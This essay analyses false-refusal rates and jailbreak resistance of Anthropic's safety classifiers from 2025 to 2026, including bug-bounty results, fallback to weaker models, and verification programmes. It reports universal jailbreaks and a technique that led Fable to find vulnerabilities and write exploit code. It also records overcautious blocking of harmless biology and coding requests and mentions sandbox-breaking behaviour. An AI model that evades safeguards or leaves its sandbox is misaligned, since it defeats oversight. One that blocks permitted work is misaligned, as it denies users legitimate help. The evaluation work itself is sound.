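Some of these differences favour the older system, such as its narrower list of forbidden content, which should have made a low refusal rate easier to achieve. The unit of measurement may favour the newer one. If the average conversation contains five queries and the classifiers block one query in 0.38% of conversations, they block only 0.076% of queries. That is close to the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design, but five queries per conversation is only a guess.

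The fairer comparison is between the 0.073% and 0.050% in the researchers' own table, a drop of 32%. About 0.31 of the 0.33 percentage points between 0.38% and 0.05% had disappeared before the researchers changed the design. The different unit of measurement and stricter limits on false positives could each explain much of that earlier drop. The 2025 paper allowed the classifiers to add up to 0.5 percentage points of refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns, while the later systems had a limit of 0.1%. Better training data may have helped too, but we can't separate these causes using the published figures.

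The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, though Anthropic's summary simply calls it deployment. In a shadow deployment, the new system checks real traffic and records what it would block, but doesn't block anything. This is a safe way to estimate refusals, but it can't show how people react to them. On a live service, a user who gets a refusal may rephrase the question and trigger the classifier again, which would raise the rate.

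The table's measurement periods are also unclear. Cunningham and colleagues chart the same refusal rates and write that they come from the first week after each system's deployment, but in the main text the final system's rate comes from the month-long test. If the systems ran at different times and on different models, the gap between 0.036% and 0.050% may partly reflect different users. The gap is unlikely to be chance if each rate covers millions of queries, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report the number.

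All four rates count correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. If one query in 10,000 sought help with weapons and the final system caught them all, a fifth of its refusals would be correct. The researchers also don't break the refusals down by subject. Running the final system on the chemistry chats and exam questions that Sharma and colleagues used in 2025 would show whether chemists have benefited from the redesign as much as other users.

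### Attacks on the redesigned systems

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust of the four. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries for the older design. The rate per query fell by almost three quarters, but the new rate is uncertain because it rests on a single discovery. The intervals below assume that discoveries are independent and equally likely at every query.

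| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The final system's interval covers most of the older design's. If the two were equally easy to break, testers would produce a split at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. They would have needed roughly 560,000 queries, with no further discovery, to bring the top of the final system's interval down to the bottom of the older design's.

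There is better evidence for reading the request and the answer together, which all three newer systems do. Between them, these systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the older design, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. The data therefore give some support to the exchange classifier, but they can't show whether the probe made the system stronger or weaker.

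The number of queries is also only a rough measure of effort. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic stopped deducting testers' queries from a fixed credit. Testers with unlimited queries may send more careless ones, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query even if the system were no stronger. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their grading rubrics, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Some of these changes should help testers and others might discourage them from reporting partial successes, so their combined effect is unknown.

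Discovery times are no more conclusive. The one vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally strong. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average.

Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They took an average of 27 hours, by the testers' own account. One attack on the exchange classifier achieved the same result and took 100 hours. For the cascade, the researchers claim only that no attack in the bounty got fully detailed answers to every question, so one may still have gotten answers with half the detail. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable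 effort.

The claim for the final system is stronger because no attack answered all eight questions at even half the detail. However, this system was tested with about a third as many queries as the cascade. The paper reports no comparable result from outside experts for this version, so it is unknown whether the people who broke the cascade could also have broken the final system.

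## Running the classifiers on Claude since 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic began running constitutional classifiers on a live product, the new Claude Opus 4. That September it reported far fewer false refusals. In June 2026 it released a much more capable model and deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology, then spent the following months unblocking the harmless ones.

### The first live classifiers

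Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the safeguards on Opus 4 as a precaution. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make CBRN weapons.

The deployed classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, though Anthropic was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. Anthropic did not intend its safeguards to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, but it acknowledged that they often did. By that standard, refusing to give the formula was a false positive.

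The constitution had also changed to include three groups of uses: those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that might be permissible but were relevant to the threats Anthropic had in mind. A model wrote prompts and answers for all three. The third group is a sensible addition, because the chemical-weapons lists of January 2025 left the status of most university chemistry undefined. Anthropic says it trained the classifiers to block harmful interactions and allow permitted ones, but doesn't explain which label the third group received.

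### Exemptions and review

Some legitimate work needs information that the classifiers block. A laboratory developing a live vaccine, for example, has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic therefore exempts some organisations from certain classifier actions. An organisation must have an established relationship with Anthropic, which checks that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt users and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

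An exemption depends on who is asking, which a classifier can't determine from the text alone. However, the conditions favour established institutions, so a doctoral student with a personal subscription would probably not qualify.

Anthropic also reviews traffic after the fact with offline monitors, which can be slower and more accurate than the live classifiers because no user is waiting for them. Anthropic uses these monitors to find attacks that got through and, along with user complaints, to estimate how often the live classifiers are wrong. The findings can improve the next classifier, but they don't help users whose requests were already refused.

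### A tenfold reduction

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that it had reduced the classifiers' false positives by a factor of ten since it first described them, and by a factor of two since it released Opus 4 in May. These figures imply a fivefold reduction before Opus 4.

The starting point for the factor of ten is unclear, because the January 2025 paper has three candidates. A tenfold reduction would bring the prototype's 44% down to 4.4%, the improved CBRN system's 1.74% to about 0.17%, or the chemical-weapons system's 0.38 percentage points to about 0.04. Anthropic probably meant the last, which it had used in its public announcement. That reduction would also give a figure close to the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic reported from a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic that winter, though the units differ. The classifiers' subject had meanwhile changed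 from chemical weapons to biological weapons to CBRN weapons in general, so the factor of ten doesn't measure progress on a fixed task.

When the classifiers interrupted a conversation, the user could continue it with Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic considered less dangerous. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* told users that an error message meant the filters had flagged their content as related to CBRN weapons, possibly by mistake. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* gave the same warning to developers who connect their own software to Claude.

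### Broad blocking with Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, was for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both forms lists new classifiers that run on Fable in addition to the CBRN classifiers. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), and work that speeds up the development of frontier AI.

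Unlike the narrow classifiers of 2025, the new ones cover offensive hacking in general, and at launch they covered most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it no longer relied on a narrow biological filter because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained the Mythos-class models for the task. Gene therapy researchers need to make such predictions, but someone designing a dangerous virus might need to as well.

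Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries for Sonnet 4.5. If every session had 20 requests with equal and independent chances of triggering a classifier, 5% of sessions would correspond to about one request in 390 (0.26%). That is about five times the Sonnet 4.5 rate, although the new classifiers also cover more subjects.

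Users soon found false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after the release and being switched to a weaker model. By the time the article came out, the question got a normal answer. AIChief describes a refusal to discuss mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Anthropic replied that it had made this tradeoff so that customers could benefit from the model sooner without the risks, and that it was working to reduce false positives.

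If the rule was to block nearly all biology, these blocks were consistent with it. Anthropic still calls them false positives, which is fairer to users. But that means it can reduce false positives either by making the classifier more accurate or by forbidding less, and readers can't tell from a single percentage which of these caused a drop.

### What fallback changes for the user

When one of Fable's new classifiers fires, a less capable model answers instead, and Anthropic promised to inform users whenever this happens. At launch, the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8. By August, biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8.

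The harm from a mistake is now the gap between the two models on the user's task. The switch makes almost no difference to someone who asks what protein is, because either model can answer well. But a virologist who chose Fable for its ability in biology loses access to that ability.

Benchmark results give some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists a score of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards, so the safeguards probably account for much of the five-point gap, though some of it may be chance. Fallback doesn't work everywhere. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened.

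Anthropic runs its CBRN classifiers on all its recent frontier models, so users can't bypass the weapons filters through fallback to another model. According to AIChief, Fable passed Opus a request for information about sarin, but both models refused to explain how to make anthrax, and the system ended the chat.

Anthropic can also more easily accept a larger number of mistakes when each one bothers users less. If a fallback bothers the average user a twentieth as much as a refusal, twenty times as many fallbacks would cause the same total annoyance. But for some people a fallback is nearly as bad as a refusal, and the average doesn't show this. A refusal rate wouldn't show it either, since a system could answer every question and still give biologists a weaker model than everyone else.

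The notice to users is important because without it, nobody outside the company could count mistaken blocks. For one of the new safeguards, Anthropic at first planned to degrade Fable's answers about frontier AI development without telling the user. According to Understanding AI, critics objected that this would make the model hard to test and to trust, and Anthropic changed to a visible fallback the next day.

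### Harmless requests inside the safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the cybersecurity classifiers are deliberately set to block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

Suppose a hypothetical classifier gives every dangerous request a score of at least 0.80, and an attacker's disguise can lower the score by up to 0.30. If the classifier blocks requests that score 0.80 or more, a disguise that brings a dangerous request below 0.80 gets it through. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 stops these disguises but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.50 and 0.80. A weak jailbreak may still get a few of those harmless requests answered, which does little damage.

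The margin soon caused a dispute. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. In its view, the technique had only given access to routine defensive work inside the margin.

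The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more. By its own account, then, the company accepted more false refusals to block something it considered low-risk. That may have been reasonable to get the model back, but programmers had to deal with the extra refusals.

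Two months later, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model. The permitted uses changed considerably in one summer, but the classifiers still block work that many security professionals do.

### Rewriting the biology constitution

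Biology provides the clearest evidence that permitted categories matter on a live product. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. The company asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

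This is the loop that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, applied on a much larger scale. It is stronger evidence than their preliminary experiments in one respect, because Anthropic measured the effect across its products. But the company had also changed which content the rules permit. A classifier told to block nearly all biology will block far less once the rules allow medicine and schoolwork, even if it is no better at telling difficult cases apart. Anthropic says that the new classifier does distinguish better between harmless requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful ends. The 85% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that better distinction.

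The change mainly helps people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or how a symptom arises. Anthropic also expects doctors and nurses to get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so a virologist may have seen no improvement. The company acknowledges that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

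To find mistakes like these, Anthropic needs to see the conversations where they occur. At Fable's launch, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. In September it started letting eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 without having their traffic kept. It also announced a system in which customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. This is better for privacy, but Anthropic may learn less about mistaken blocks at companies that use it.

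### Percentages with different baselines

Anthropic has reported its progress since 2025 mostly as relative reductions.

| Date | Model | Reported change or rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | False positives down by a factor of 10 | Anthropic's first description of them |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | False positives down by a factor of 2 | Opus 4 in May 2025 |
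| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions | No comparison |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | Fable 5.1 |

The announcements describe some of these figures inconsistently. In August the 85% applied to all biology-related fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be right only if such requests made up nearly all the fallbacks, or if research requests also triggered far fewer fallbacks. The same announcement gives the 60% once as a reduction in false positives and once as a reduction in all interventions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

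The 60% reduction is also measured against a favorable baseline, the previous set of safeguards on Fable 5, which presumably includes the stricter classifier added at the start of July. If that classifier had raised the number of interventions by half, from 100 to 150, a 60% reduction would leave 60. Programmers would then see 40% fewer interventions than at Fable's launch.

The figures for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, come from early tests on three of its products. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, the overall reduction of 55% implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. This estimate is rough because all three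 percentages are rounded, but it suggests that programmers and security staff have requests blocked more often than biologists do.

If the biology figures were comparable, the two reductions together would leave about 9% of the fallbacks at launch. All these counts include correct blocks, so they would also fall if a classifier missed more attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1.

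### Access for verified professionals

The exemptions of 2025 have grown into two programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals Claude models with looser biology safeguards, and the Cyber Verification Program does the same for defensive security work. In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. By then it had enrolled the first life scientists, in partnership with the US government. It had expanded both programmes by November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

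Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams can apply through the cybersecurity programme for advanced capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, as well as Mythos. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's code-scanning product without joining the programme.

These programmes address the false refusals that permitted categories can't fix because harmless and harmful requests look the same. They do little for people without an institution to vouch for them, such as independent security researchers and students, so the wording of the permitted categories still determines which model answers their requests.

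### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Outside evidence of false refusals consists mostly of complaints and single examples. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company founder Joseph Perla says that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time. Such reports show that false refusals lost Anthropic some goodwill, but not how common they were.

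One preprint, *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), does include counts. It asked five language models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous, using 100 harmless sequences and 100 safe stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no verdict on 18 of the harmless sequences and 71 of the stand-ins, while Claude Sonnet 5 gave none on 37 and 57, respectively. Both models declined more often when the sequence resembled a toxin, but Sonnet separated the two groups poorly.

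These verdict counts don't show whether a classifier blocked the requests or the models themselves declined. Classifiers are a plausible cause, because Ali and colleagues report that the provider's usage-policy filter blocked the requests to Opus in an earlier run. But the researchers also gave the models the option to abstain. They made each request only once, although the same request doesn't always get the same result.

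Even if classifiers caused every missing verdict, 18% and 37% would not measure how often biologists are refused. Few biologists paste in a bare sequence and ask whether it is dangerous, and a request worded that way may look suspicious. Neither model is Fable, which has stricter biology classifiers.

Anthropic hasn't published the current constitutions behind its live classifiers, so a biologist can't check which uses the August revision permits. The company also hasn't published false-refusal rates by profession, and there is no independent measurement of false refusals on live traffic.

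The verification programmes would make such a measurement fairly easy for Fable. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, approved biologists and security researchers could send a week of ordinary work to both and record every request where Fable fell back. Outside experts could then judge which of those requests were harmless.
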